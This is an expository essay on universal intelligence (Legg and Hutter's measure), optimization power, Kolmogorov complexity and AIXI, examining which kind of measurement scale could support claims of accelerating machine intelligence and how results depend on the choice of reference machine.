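# Universal intelligence and optimization power as absolute scales of machine intelligence

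## What a claim about growing intelligence needs from a measure

Universal intelligence and optimization power are two proposed measures of how capable an agent is, without comparing it with humans. An agent here is any rule that chooses the next action from everything observed so far, whether a program, an animal or a person carries it out. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) proposes averaging an agent's success over every environment that a computer could simulate. Optimization power, proposed by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, measures in bits how unlikely the outcome an agent achieves would be by chance. Both measures bear on the disputed claim, made by some philosophers and AI researchers, that machine intelligence will grow faster and faster once machines can improve their own design. That claim needs a quantity whose growth one could measure, at least in principle.

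The philosopher Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, defines a singularity hypothesis as one that specifies a quantity, predicts that it will grow at an accelerating rate, and predicts that this growth will lead to a break in human history. In the version Thorstad examines, the quantity is the general intelligence of artificial agents. This version goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1966 that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than any human at all such activities could design even better machines. Thorstad mostly disputes the predicted growth and grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent concept.

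"Growth rate" can mean relative or absolute growth, and the strength of the hypothesis depends on which one applies. Relative growth is the percentage change in a quantity per unit of time, so a rise from 1 to 2 units of intelligence is as fast as a rise from 2 to 4 over the same period. Absolute growth is the change in magnitude per unit of time, so a rise from 1 to 2 is as fast as a rise from 2 to 3. Exponential growth, in which a quantity doubles at fixed intervals, accelerates only in the absolute sense, because each doubling adds more units than the last while the percentage growth per year stays the same. Exponential growth can also be slow. Thorstad calculates that intelligence growing at 2 percent a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, and even if it doubled every two years, it would take twenty.

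Most writers on an "intelligence explosion" have therefore meant something faster, usually hyperbolic growth, which accelerates in both senses because the percentage rate rises as the quantity grows. A quantity that doubles in a year, then in six months, then in three months, and so on, passes every finite value before the second year is over.

Thorstad uses an example from computer hardware to object to leaving intelligence undefined. The best circuits of 1972 held 3,500 transistors, and those of 2022 held 114 billion. If intelligence rose in proportion to hardware, computers became 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years. Thorstad expects many readers to find this implausible, and asks anyone who asserts it to explain what notion of intelligence makes sense of such a large increase. They should also show that intelligence in that sense has the effects the hypothesis requires, for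 instance that more of it brings a proportional gain in the ability to design intelligent machines.

The same figures fit a very different history. A 33-million-fold increase is almost exactly 25 doublings. If each doubling of the transistor count adds one unit of intelligence, computers gained 25 units in fifty years, or half a unit a year, without acceleration. The two histories use the same transistor counts and differ only in how they convert them into intelligence. Choosing between them requires a view about what kind of scale intelligence has.

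### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) drew up the standard classification of scales. He defined measurement as any assignment of numerals to things according to rules, and classified scales by how far the numerals can be changed and still serve their purpose. For example, *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) points out that inches and centimetres are equally legitimate units of length, so on Stevens's principle the only statistics worth using are those that converting between the two leaves intact.

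An ordinal scale records only order. In Stevens's example of mineral hardness, harder minerals get higher numbers, and any other numbers in the same order would work equally well. With an ordinal scale of machine intelligence, we could say that intelligence rose or that one machine overtook another, but not how much or how fast intelligence rose.

An interval scale also fixes which differences are equal. Temperature in Centigrade or Fahrenheit is an example, and we convert between the two by multiplying by one constant and adding another. A day that warms from 10 to 12 and then to 16 degrees Centigrade warms from 50 to 53.6 and then to 60.8 degrees Fahrenheit, and the second rise is twice the first on both scales. So claims about absolute growth, including claims that it is accelerating, make sense on an interval scale. Claims about percentage growth don't, because the percentage depends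 on which scale we use. The same rise is 100 percent in Centigrade (from 10 to 20 degrees) but 36 percent in Fahrenheit (from 50 to 68).

A ratio scale also has a true zero, so only the unit is left to choose. Length is measured on a ratio scale, and a plank twice as long as another in inches is also twice as long in centimetres. On such a scale, "doubled", "grew by 10 percent a year" and "33 million times" are all meaningful. By the conditions in Narens (1981), if φ is one proper way of assigning the numbers, a ratio scale also allows every rφ with r positive, an interval scale every rφ + s with r positive, and an ordinal scale every strictly increasing transformation of φ that keeps the same range of values.

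An ordinal scale, which only ranks agents, cannot show whether growth in intelligence is explosive or slowing, because any rescaling that preserves the ranking is equally valid. For example, yearly scores of 2, 4, 8 and 16 accelerate, their base-2 logarithms (1, 2, 3 and 4) rise steadily, and the base-2 logarithms of those (0, 1, 1.58 and 2) rise more and more slowly. All three series put the four years in the same order.

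Stevens placed intelligence tests among the ordinal scales that try to approximate interval scales, and saw no need to define zero intelligence. Strictly, one should not average scores on an ordinal scale. Stevens tolerated the practice because it often leads to fruitful results, but warned that the averages are wrong to the extent that successive steps on the scale differ in size. This tolerance may do little harm in grading schoolchildren. But a claim that growth is accelerating compares the sizes of successive steps, so an argument for it that treats those steps as equal assumes what is in dispute.

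The difficulty also affects the evidence against rapid growth. Thorstad cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues (2022) of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs, in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. The survey measured performance in chess and Go by Elo rating. Each gain of 400 Elo points multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so a program that gains 400 points every decade improves linearly in Elo and exponentially in odds. Thorstad invites critics to supply other metrics that show consistent exponential increase. The Elo case suggests that such a metric is easy to supply but hard to justify as the right measure of intelligence.

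### Measures without a population

In this field, "absolute" can describe a measure of intelligence as well as its growth. An absolute measure is defined without reference to human norms or a population of test-takers, and it allows comparison across all agents. IQ meets neither condition. Under the psychologist William Stern's original quotient, a ten-year-old who performed like a normal twelve-year-old had an IQ of 120. Modern tests don't use mental age, and their scores are fitted to a bell curve with a mean of 100. Both versions, as Legg and Hutter observe, give a person's standing relative to some larger group.

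Scoring against a population average is awkward for machines, because some may outperform others by many orders of magnitude and the spread of their performance shifts with every advance in technology. Worse, such a score can't show growth in the average if testers keep resetting that average to 100. If every member of the population became far more capable overnight, the new mean would again be 100. Legg and Hutter wanted a number that depends on the agent alone, so that they could place a person, a dog, a fly and a chess computer on a single scale.

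Being absolute in this sense does not determine a measure's type of scale. Centigrade temperature is not defined relative to a population of objects, yet 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. Similarly, a measure of intelligence could be independent of all human norms and still support only a ranking.

A measure that drops human norms also needs another way to choose and weight its problems. An IQ score depends on the testers' choices of problems and weights, which reflect their culture and their theory of intelligence. Legg and Hutter use the theory of computation to make both choices. They include every environment that a computer can simulate and weight each one by its simplicity, which requires a measure of simplicity that does not rest on human taste.

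### Kolmogorov complexity

They use the length of a computer program as their measure. A Turing machine is an idealized computer with an endless tape of cells, a head that reads or writes one cell at a time, and a finite list of rules for what the head does next. An ordinary Turing machine carries out one procedure, while a universal Turing machine can carry out any of them by taking a description of another machine, together with that machine's input, and imitating it step by step. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) explains that Turing machines, Python and Lisp can all compute the same functions. They differ in how long a program each needs for a given job, so anyone measuring things by program length has to pick one universal machine, called the reference machine, on which to measure it.

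The unit of length is the bit, a single binary digit. Bits also measure improbability, because an event of probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise. Bédard illustrates the link with a race among eight horses whose chances of winning are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and, for each of the four outsiders, 1/64. Someone transmitting many results can give the favourite a one-bit codeword and each outsider a six-bit one. The average is then 2 bits per race, compared with 3 for codewords of equal length. A length of n bits thus corresponds to a probability of 2⁻ⁿ, and either can be converted into the other.

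The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that makes the reference machine U print x and stop:

K(x) = min { length of p : U(p) = x }

The first ten billion digits of π have frequencies like those of random digits, so a statistical code has nothing to exploit, and sending them at four bits per digit takes 40 billion bits. But a short program can sum a known series for π and stop after ten billion digits, so K is tiny by comparison. A typical record of coin tosses, by contrast, has no description much shorter than itself, because there are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs that are more than ten bits shorter. Fewer than one string in a thousand can therefore have a program that saves more than ten bits.

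In the version of K used here, the machine must be able to determine from the program itself where it ends, so no complete program can be the beginning of another. If each program that halts is assigned the value 2^(−length), these values therefore add up to at most 1 and can serve as probabilities.

No program can compute K for every object. Running all programs to find the shortest one that prints x fails because some never stop, and no general procedure can identify which. Bédard proves the impossibility by turning an old puzzle, the Berry paradox, into a program. Suppose someone had a program for computing K. They could extend it to go through the strings in order and print the first one with a complexity above B bits. The new program consists of a fixed part plus the number B, which takes roughly 2 log₂ B bits to write. If the fixed part were 1,000 bits long and B were a million, the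 new program would be about 1,040 bits long. Yet it would print a string that, by assumption, no program of a million bits or fewer can print. This contradiction shows that the program for computing K cannot exist.

K(x) can still be approximated from above. *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?* (Vitányi, 2020) describes a method that runs every program up to a certain length for t steps, records the length of the shortest one that has printed x, and repeats with a larger t. The estimate never rises and eventually reaches K(x), but no general procedure can decide whether it has done so, and for any fixed t it is still too high for infinitely many strings. File compressors also give only an upper limit on complexity. A compressor with no method for generating π would store its digits at almost full length, even though a short program can produce them.

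So far everything has depended on the reference machine, which seems to bring back the arbitrariness that the definition was meant to remove. The answer is the invariance theorem, which Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin each proved in the 1960s and which, according to *Algorithmic Information Theory*, a non-technical guide, many regard as the birth of the field. For two suitable universal machines U and V there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

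|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

This is because each machine can imitate the other. If we put an interpreter, a program that makes U behave like V, in front of the shortest program that prints x on V, the combination prints x on U. Its length is K_V(x) plus the length of the interpreter, so the shortest program on U can be no longer than that. Exchanging the two machines gives the bound in the other direction. The interpreter doesn't depend on x, so neither does the constant. For example, the shortest Lisp program and the shortest Python program for a text can differ by at most a fixed number of bits, however long the text is.

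*Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) reproduces Kolmogorov's remark that, for reasonable choices of machine, the complexity of the text of *War and Peace* is practically unique. Legg and Hutter likewise expect the constant to be small for reasonable machines. But both claims depend heavily on which machines count as reasonable. Vitányi describes a machine that accepts a program only if it is written out twice in a row. This machine is universal, but it doubles every complexity, so no constant bounds the difference. The invariance theorem holds only for machines that logicians call optimal, which can imitate any other machine by adding a fixed number of bits to the program.

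Even for optimal machines the constant may be large, and then it can be ignored only for long strings. A constant of a thousand bits hardly matters for a novel but is far larger than a string of twenty bits. Vitányi raises this objection against researchers who estimated the complexity of very short strings from the output of small Turing machines. The values were probably below 20 bits, while the constant their method ignored was, in Vitányi's judgment, much larger than 100.

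In Stevens's terms, changing the reference machine preserves less of a scale's structure than converting inches to centimetres, or even Centigrade to Fahrenheit. The shift in K can differ from one string to the next, as long as it stays within the constant bound set by the invariance theorem. Two strings whose complexities differ by less than twice that constant may therefore switch order when the machine changes, and the theorem guarantees their order only when the gap is wider.

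## Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence score

Legg and Hutter use Kolmogorov complexity to weight problems, but they start from psychologists' definitions of intelligence. They compared ten and found that most describe an individual who interacts with an environment, succeeds relative to some goal, and copes with situations that are not fully predictable. They condensed these into a working definition of intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The rest of their construction defines each part of that phrase mathematically.

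The definition counts mental abilities such as reasoning, planning and memory only through their effect on success. A machine that looked up every answer in a gigantic precomputed table would therefore count as very intelligent if it succeeded widely enough, and Legg and Hutter accept this. They also leave out efficiency, because we wouldn't call a rat with human powers of learning and problem-solving more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller. Two machines with the same score may therefore differ a millionfold in the computing power they use.

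### Actions, observations and rewards

In each cycle, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible. Legg and Hutter chose rewards because a tester can't explain a task in words to a dog or a machine without language, but can reward the right behaviour. Each environment has its own rule for what earns reward, so the task varies even though the goal stays the same.

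In one of their examples, an agent guesses how many heads will show when two 50-cent coins land, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. The possible actions are 0, 1 and 2, the observation is how the coins landed, and the reward is 0 or 1 dollar. Fair coins show exactly one head half the time, so the best policy is to always guess 1. If the coins are biased, a good agent notices after some rounds and changes its guess. Specifying this environment only requires the probability of each observation and reward, given everything that has happened so far. The agent's rule gives the probability of each action, given the same history.

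When rewards are simply added up, which of two agents scores higher can depend on how long they run. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per cycle, while another explores for 80 cycles, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1 per cycle. After 100 cycles the first has about 90 and the second has 36. After 1,000 cycles the first has about 900 and the second has 936. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains agents by reward, usually handle this by discounting, which means multiplying each reward by a fixed factor for every cycle of delay. With a factor of 0.95, a reward 100 cycles away counts for less than 1 percent of its original value, and the agent in effect plans about 20 cycles ahead. Legg and Hutter rejected discounting because every horizon is too short for some task. Looking five moves ahead is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess.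 They also wanted a single definition, without a parameter that each tester could set differently.

Instead, they admit only environments in which the total reward can never exceed 1, however long the interaction lasts. The coin game breaks this rule as described, but it would comply if the prize were half a dollar in the first round and halved in every round after that. Another environment might pay nothing for a million cycles and then pay 1 for a finished task. Each environment thus has its own balance between early and late rewards. The success of an agent π in an environment μ is then

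V(π, μ) = expected value of r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + … ≤ 1

where r₁ is the reward in the first cycle, r₂ the reward in the second, and so on.

### Weighting environments by simplicity

Legg and Hutter's "wide range" consists of every environment of this kind whose probabilities a computer can calculate. Coin tossing is included because a short program can calculate the odds, even though no program can predict the tosses. Most of the excluded environments have no finite description, so nobody could test an agent in them. Legg and Hutter also point out that all known laws of physics are computable.

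This class is infinite, so its members cannot all have the same positive weight, because the weights would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter give each environment the weight 2^(−K(μ)), where K(μ) is its Kolmogorov complexity in bits. Every additional bit halves the weight. The universal intelligence score of an agent is the weighted sum of its successes:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the class

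The weights add up to at most 1 and so does the reward in each environment, so Υ always lies between 0 and 1.

Legg and Hutter justify this weighting by Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests rely on the same principle. Asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits these four numbers but gives 58 as the fifth, which a tester would mark wrong. An agent in an unfamiliar environment faces the same problem, since its observations so far fit many possible environments. If simple environments have more weight, agents that favor simple explanations earn more reward on average.

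An environment's weight depends on its complexity, which is different from the difficulty of the task. Legg and Hutter describe a complex environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does, so any agent succeeds in it. A simple environment can also require an enormous amount of computation. The rules of Go are short, and a short program could in principle play it perfectly by working through every continuation, though not in any realistic time. Υ does not take running time into account, so that program would get full credit.

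To see how the weights work, suppose that only three environments existed, with complexities of 2, 4 and 10 bits, and that agents A and B earned the rewards below.

| K (bits) | Weight | A's reward | B's reward | Added to A's score | Added to B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1250 | 0.1500 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0313 | 0.0313 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.0009 | 0 |
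| Υ | | | | about 0.157 | about 0.181 |

B scores higher, although it fails completely in the most complex environment. Its small lead in the simplest environment puts it 0.025 ahead, while A's near-perfect result in the complex one gains A less than 0.001. A would need the same lead in 29 ten-bit environments to catch up. The full sum may well contain that many, since there are far more ten-bit programs than two-bit ones. So A could still score higher overall, but only if its skill works across many complex environments.

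### From a random agent to AIXI

No one can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. Later researchers have tried to estimate it by sampling, but Legg and Hutter ranked some simple agents by reasoning about how they would perform. They ranked an agent that acts at random lowest, apart from agents that are trying to fail. They also ranked Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, very low, because it excels in one environment, which has little weight, and is useless elsewhere. They remark that if someone changed the rules of chess, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would need its engineers to modify it.

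The next agent, which Legg and Hutter call "basic", keeps a table of its observations, the actions it took and the rewards that followed. When an observation recurs, 90 percent of the time the agent takes the action with the best record, and otherwise it takes a random action. They rank it above the random agent because almost every environment has some regularity that such a table can exploit, and above Deep Blue because Deep Blue misses even trivial regularities in the simplest environments.

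The "two-back" agent has a table that covers the last two cycles. This helps in an environment Legg and Hutter describe that rewards the agent only for doing the opposite of what it did the time before. The best policy is to alternate, which the basic agent can't learn because its table doesn't link one action to the previous one. The "two-forward" agent also looks ahead, which helps in an environment modelled on a playground slide. Resting at the bottom earns a small reward. Climbing earns nothing, but in the next cycle the agent slides down and earns a much larger reward. With the values Legg and Hutter chose, climbing and sliding earn more than five times as much as resting for two cycles. The two-back agent considers only the next reward, so it stays at the bottom except when a random action sends it up. The two-forward agent adds up its estimates of the next two rewards, so it climbs.

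The resulting order matches intuition, and Legg and Hutter count this in favour of their measure. Their arguments for the order are weaker than proofs, though. They reason that each new agent generalizes the one before and so can adapt to everything its predecessor could. But a larger table takes longer to fill, and when rewards shrink over time, an agent that learns later collects less. In the alternating environment the reward halves every cycle, so an agent that needs ten cycles to learn the pattern has already missed more than 99 percent of the available reward. In environments where the basic agent's table is sufficient, the two-back agent may learn more slowly and score lower. Legg and Hutter claim only that the ordering holds in general, and concede that it is usually hard to establish which of two more complex agents scores higher.

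The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined several years before the measure. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives its rule for choosing the action in cycle k in one line, here with the variable of each operation in parentheses:

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each q is a program that might be the environment, and ℓ(q) is its length. The last sum includes only programs that reproduce everything AIXI has observed so far, followed by the particular future under consideration. Shorter programs get more weight, and AIXI learns by discarding programs that get an observation wrong. The square bracket adds up the rewards from now until cycle m, AIXI's last. The alternation of "max" and "Σ" resembles a chess program's lookahead.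 AIXI picks the best action at each of its own turns and averages over the possible replies at each of the environment's.

AIXI has the highest Υ almost by definition, because it maximizes expected reward under the same weights that Υ uses. Legg and Hutter say openly that they derived Υ from an ordering of agents that Hutter had constructed to reflect the equations for AIXI. AIXI's top score is therefore not independent evidence that Υ measures intelligence or that AIXI is intelligent.

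Theorems about how AIXI performs would be better evidence, and Hutter lists several. AIXI learns to predict its environment correctly. It is also Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in some. And a variant of AIXI eventually gets as much reward as an agent that knew the environment from the start. But Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that every agent is Pareto optimal when all computable environments count. For any agent and any rival that behaves differently from it at some point, there is a computable environment that leads both to that point, then gives full reward forever for the first agent's choice and nothing for any other. The rival does worse there, so it cannot be at least as good everywhere. They add that the theorem about the variant doesn't apply to the full class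 of computable environments. AIXI still gets the top score on Υ, but only if the scorer uses AIXI's own reference machine.

No computer can run AIXI, but Leike and Hutter also showed that ordinary programs can come arbitrarily close to its score. Such a program uses a table of the actions AIXI would take in every possible history up to a fixed number of cycles. After that it can do anything, because their version of the measure discounts later rewards, leaving little to lose. The table would be astronomically large, and nobody has a method for filling it in.

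Legg and Hutter do not say where humans would rank. A person should do well in very simple environments, but much of the human brain is specialized for signals from human senses, and most computable environments don't send such signals. Legg and Hutter suggest that a human's score might not be that high compared with some machine learning algorithms, but say this is hard to know without experiments. This uncertainty makes Υ harder to use in arguments about machines overtaking people.

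### Where the units come from

Legg and Hutter describe Υ as a single scale for comparing any two agents directly, and as "in no way anthropocentric". It avoids IQ's defect of making one agent's score depend on how others perform. But Υ still needs a unit, which is reward.

Leike and Hutter make this clear by rewriting Υ as the total reward an agent expects in one composite environment. An environment is drawn at random with the probabilities given by the weights, and the agent then plays without knowing which one was drawn. The random draw is essential because, as Alexander (2019) proved in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, no single deterministic environment could serve as a measure of intelligence. In such an environment, a second agent can earn the same reward as a clever one by producing the same list of actions while ignoring every observation.

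The lottery also gives meaning to differences between scores. In *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence*, Alexander, Du and colleagues (2023) consider an agent that tosses a weighted coin before it starts and then behaves throughout as one of two other agents. They prove that its score is the corresponding weighted average of the two agents' scores. An agent that tosses a fair coin to choose between agents that score 0.2 and 0.6 therefore scores 0.4. In that sense, the step from 0.2 to 0.4 equals the step from 0.4 to 0.6.

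The proof takes some care because an agent in Legg and Hutter's framework is only a rule from histories to actions, with no private memory to store the result of a coin toss. Alexander and colleagues instead construct a rule that uses the agent's past actions as the record. For example, an agent that mixes "always go left" and "always go right" equally chooses its first move at random, then repeats that move forever.

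With the reference machine fixed, then, Υ is an interval scale on which equal steps are equal steps in expected reward. But the theorem holds for any weights on the environments, however absurd, so it can't show that these are also equal steps in intelligence.

The sizes of the rewards are also partly arbitrary. Alexander observes that multiplying all the rewards in an environment by 10,000, or by 0.00001, leaves an equivalent environment. Legg and Hutter's limit of 1 rules out many of the increases but none of the reductions. If we divide the rewards in the two-bit environment from the example above by 100 and keep its weight, A scores about 0.0334 and B about 0.0328, so A wins, although neither agent does anything differently. Legg and Hutter's class contains every version of a task that respects the limit, so they don't pick the reward sizes by hand. But the versions with the shortest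 programs have the most weight, so how much success at one task counts relative to success at another depends on which reward sizes have short programs on the reference machine.

Legg and Hutter also concede that reward is, strictly speaking, an interpretation of the state of the world. Rewards for particular agents are not part of the universe itself, and in humans the interpretation happens internally, as when someone touches something hot and feels pain. But if agents controlled their own rewards, a perfect agent could give itself the maximum, and the framework would be meaningless. Legg and Hutter think a more accurate framework would have a separate goal system that observes the environment and rewards the agent, but for simplicity they treat that system as part of the environment.

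This simplification matters when the agents are people. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, argues that rewards can't support a fair comparison between humans and AI. If both play a puzzle game, the AI may pursue only the score, while a person may give up some points for enjoyment. The person's result then reflects motivation as well as ability. Υ can still assign scores to a person, a dog and a chess computer, but the scores compare their abilities only if all three pursue the same reward signal.

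Chen also objects that nobody can add up results over all environments, because nobody can list or test them all. This objection applies more to testing than to the definition, since an infinite sum can have an exact value that nobody can calculate.

### Whether zero means anything

In the 2007 version, no agent can score 0, because the class includes environments that give the full reward whatever the agent does. Leike and Hutter call such an environment heaven. No agent can score 1 either, because the class also includes hell, which never gives any reward. The lowest score belongs to a variant of AIXI that minimizes its expected reward. Scoring that low takes as much skill as scoring high, because an agent must understand an environment to avoid all of its rewards.

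The guaranteed rewards make percentages unreliable. Suppose we add a three-bit heaven to the example. Both agents gain 0.125, so A now has about 0.282 and B about 0.306. The gap is still 0.024, but B's lead has fallen from 15 percent to 9 percent. As with Centigrade temperatures, only the differences are meaningful, so whether a machine's Υ has doubled depends partly on how much guaranteed reward the class contains.

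Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, show how to make a score of zero meaningful. They let rewards run from −1 to 1, so that environments can also punish. Every environment then has a mirror image, identical except that all rewards have the opposite sign. They show how to modify a reference machine so that an environment and its mirror image have the same complexity, by making every program begin with a keyword for its sign convention. On such a machine, heaven and its mirror image cancel out. An agent that ignores its rewards behaves the same in any environment and its mirror image, so it loses in one whatever it gains in the other, and its score is exactly zero. Agents that tend to collect punishments score below zero.

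This zero marks an agent that makes no use of reward, not necessarily one without ability. A program that played brilliant chess while ignoring its rewards would score 0, because every environment that rewards winning has an equally weighted counterpart that punishes it. The zero also depends on the decision to build the machine with this symmetry. Alexander and Hutter consider the symmetry natural and reasonable but don't claim that it is a law. On a machine without it, the same chess program could score above or below zero.

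### Objections to the simplicity weighting

Alexander objects that Υ is biased toward agents that do well in simple environments. Almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, which is about the length of a dozen typed characters, yet the score depends almost entirely on performance in the rest.

Alexander gives the figure of 100 bits only as an example, and the share of the total weight above it depends on the reference machine. Each additional bit halves the weight of a single environment but can almost double the number of environments, so the combined weight of all environments of a given length may fall slowly as length increases. If the environments of n bits together weighed 1/(n(n + 1)), for instance, those above 100 bits would hold about 1 percent of the total. On some machines they might hold considerably more. The objection applies whatever the figure, because the total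 weight is finite. There must be some length above which the remaining environments hardly matter, and only finitely many environments lie below it.

Legg and Hutter intended part of this effect, since it keeps Deep Blue near the bottom of the scale. But it applies to any specialized skill, however valuable. An environment that takes 1,000 bits to describe has a weight below 10⁻³⁰⁰, so going from complete failure to perfection in it would add almost nothing to an agent's score. In Good's argument for an intelligence explosion, the skill that matters is designing intelligent machines. If describing that job takes thousands of bits, machines could become far better at it with hardly any change in Υ, unless the improvement also helped them in many other environments.

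In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the economists Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski welcome the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions across many environments, but reject the principle behind the weights. They call "simplicity" a vague word that people interpret in very different ways, and say they know of no serious foundation for believing that simpler environments or hypotheses are more likely to be true. They point out that the simple and the complex exist side by side in nature, as elementary particles do with the molecules, planets and galaxies they form.

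In defence, Legg and Hutter argue that people generally regard using Occam's razor as rational, and that intelligence means doing what one should expect to work, even if it then fails. They imagine a man who lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks "Yes or no?" about each. A player who says yes gets the note. After a dozen rounds any sensible player says yes, unaware that the man will shoot anyone who gives that answer in round 13. A less intelligent player who has not noticed the pattern may say no and survive. Legg and Hutter think we should still call the first player more intelligent, and that a measure of intelligence should reward such reasoning on average.

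The charge of vagueness has little force against K, which is exact once someone has chosen a reference machine, although that choice brings back some of the disagreement. Dominitz and Manski also object that scientists use the razor to select one hypothesis when several fit the evidence. Υ doesn't do this, because it gives every computable environment some weight. Hutter combines Occam's advice with that of Epicurus, who taught that one should keep every hypothesis consistent with the evidence.

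The objection about truth is harder to answer. Legg and Hutter show that sensible people reason as if simple explanations were more likely, but not that simple environments are more common. This difference matters when data are missing, a problem Dominitz and Manski study. Recent election polls in the United States commonly have response rates below 2 percent. The people who don't respond may vote like those who do, or quite differently, and collecting more answers at the same rate can't settle which. An agent that weighted the two hypotheses by 2^(−K) would keep favouring the one with the shorter program, whether or not it was true. Dominitz and Manski prefer to make weak assumptions and report the full range of conclusions consistent with those assumptions.

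But anyone who wants a single score needs some unequal weighting. The "no free lunch" theorems show that all methods do equally well on average if every possible problem of a given kind counts the same. Legg and Hutter reply to critics who cite these theorems that they don't apply to Υ, because its weights are unequal. The alternative is to do without weights. Dominitz and Manski describe one rule that almost all decision theorists accept, which is to discard any option that is never better than some other option and sometimes worse. In the example, this rule discards neither A nor B, since each does better somewhere. Leike and Hutter proved that every agent is Pareto optimal across all computable environments, so there the rule discards no agent.

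## How the score changes with the reference machine

The invariance theorem limits the effect of the reference machine on Kolmogorov complexity to a constant, but it limits the effect on Υ much less. Legg and Hutter concede that changing the machine can reverse the ranking of two agents, and later work has shown how much rankings can depend on this choice.

### From a constant in K to a factor in Υ

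Take two reference machines, U and V. Let c be the length of the interpreter that makes U behave like V, and c′ the length of the one that makes V behave like U. An environment can then cost at most c bits more on U than on V, and at most c′ bits less. Every bit halves the weight, so these additive constants become factors. The weight on U is at least 2^(−c) times and at most 2^(c′) times the weight on V. The same limits apply to the whole sum, so for every agent π

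2^(−c) × Υ_V(π) ≤ Υ_U(π) ≤ 2^(c′) × Υ_V(π)

Switching from V to U may raise one agent's score and lower another's, each by the largest possible factor, so the theorem fixes the ratio of their scores only within a factor of 2^(c + c′). If each interpreter is 100 bits long, that factor is 2²⁰⁰, or more than 10⁶⁰. The theorem guarantees that one agent ranks higher on both machines only if it outscores the other by more than this factor on one of them. Alexander and Hutter's version of the score, in which rewards can also be negative, lacks this guarantee because a sum of positive and negative terms can change sign when its weights change.

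A difference of a few bits in program length can reverse a ranking. Suppose the shortest program for a maze is 2 bits long on U and 5 bits long on V, while the shortest program for a guessing game is 5 bits long on U and 2 bits long on V. Agent C earns 0.8 in the maze and 0.2 in the game, and agent D earns 0.2 in the maze and 0.8 in the game. Environments with shorter programs get more weight, so C ranks above D on U and below D on V.

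| Reference machine | C's score | D's score | C's score divided by D's |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | 0.8/4 + 0.2/32 = 0.206 | 0.2/4 + 0.8/32 = 0.075 | 2.75 |
| V | 0.8/32 + 0.2/4 = 0.075 | 0.2/32 + 0.8/4 = 0.206 | 0.36 |

If D were C's successor, measured machine intelligence would fall by almost two thirds on U and nearly triple on V. The ratio of their scores differs between the two machines by a factor of about 7.6, well within the theorem's bound. The complexities differ by 3 bits in each direction, so each interpreter must be at least 3 bits long, and the bound is at least 64. Including other environments would bring the ratios closer to 1, but if C and D earn the same reward in all of them, their order still reverses between U and V.

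Changing the reference machine can therefore change how Υ ranks agents. On a fixed machine, equal differences in Υ correspond to equal differences in expected reward, but two differences that are equal on one machine may be unequal on another. A claim that Υ has grown means little unless the reference machine is specified.

The same dependence does much less harm in prediction, where AIXI's theory began. Solomonoff induction predicts a sequence by weighting every program that could have produced it, and the number of errors it makes is at most a multiple of the sequence's complexity. Using a different machine changes that limit only by a constant. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) therefore treats the choice of machine as a problem only for short sequences. For any short sequence and any continuation, some machine predicts that continuation, but the predictions stop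 depending on the machine as the data accumulate. A forecaster can speed this up by putting existing scientific knowledge in front of the sequence.

Υ is an expectation over environments taken before the agent has observed anything, so no data have corrected the weights set by the reference machine. An agent's actions also influence which data it sees, so it may never correct a wrong expectation. A forecaster who expects rain tomorrow will find out whether it rains, but an agent that never opens a door because it expects disaster behind it will not find out what is there.

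### Machines built to favour an agent

In *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, Hibbard (2008) showed how to build a reference machine on which a single environment decides almost the entire score. The program "1" runs that environment, which gives it a weight of 1/2. Programs that start with 1 to n zeros followed by a 1 never halt. If a program starts with n + 1 zeros, the machine runs the rest as an ordinary universal machine would. This rule makes the machine universal, but the n + 1 zeros keep the combined weight of all other environments below 2^(−n).

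With n = 20, every agent's score is half its reward in the chosen environment, to within a millionth. If that environment is chess, Deep Blue outranks every agent that plays noticeably worse, although Legg and Hutter placed Deep Blue near the bottom of their scale. Hibbard concluded that the reference machine must be constrained in some way for the measure to be unbiased.

Leike and Hutter looked for the worst effects a choice of machine can have. They work with universal priors, which are sets of weights that give every computable environment some positive probability. Their main tool is a simple lemma. If we scale down the weights from any machine and give the freed weight to one computable environment, the result is still a universal prior, because every environment keeps some positive weight, however small.

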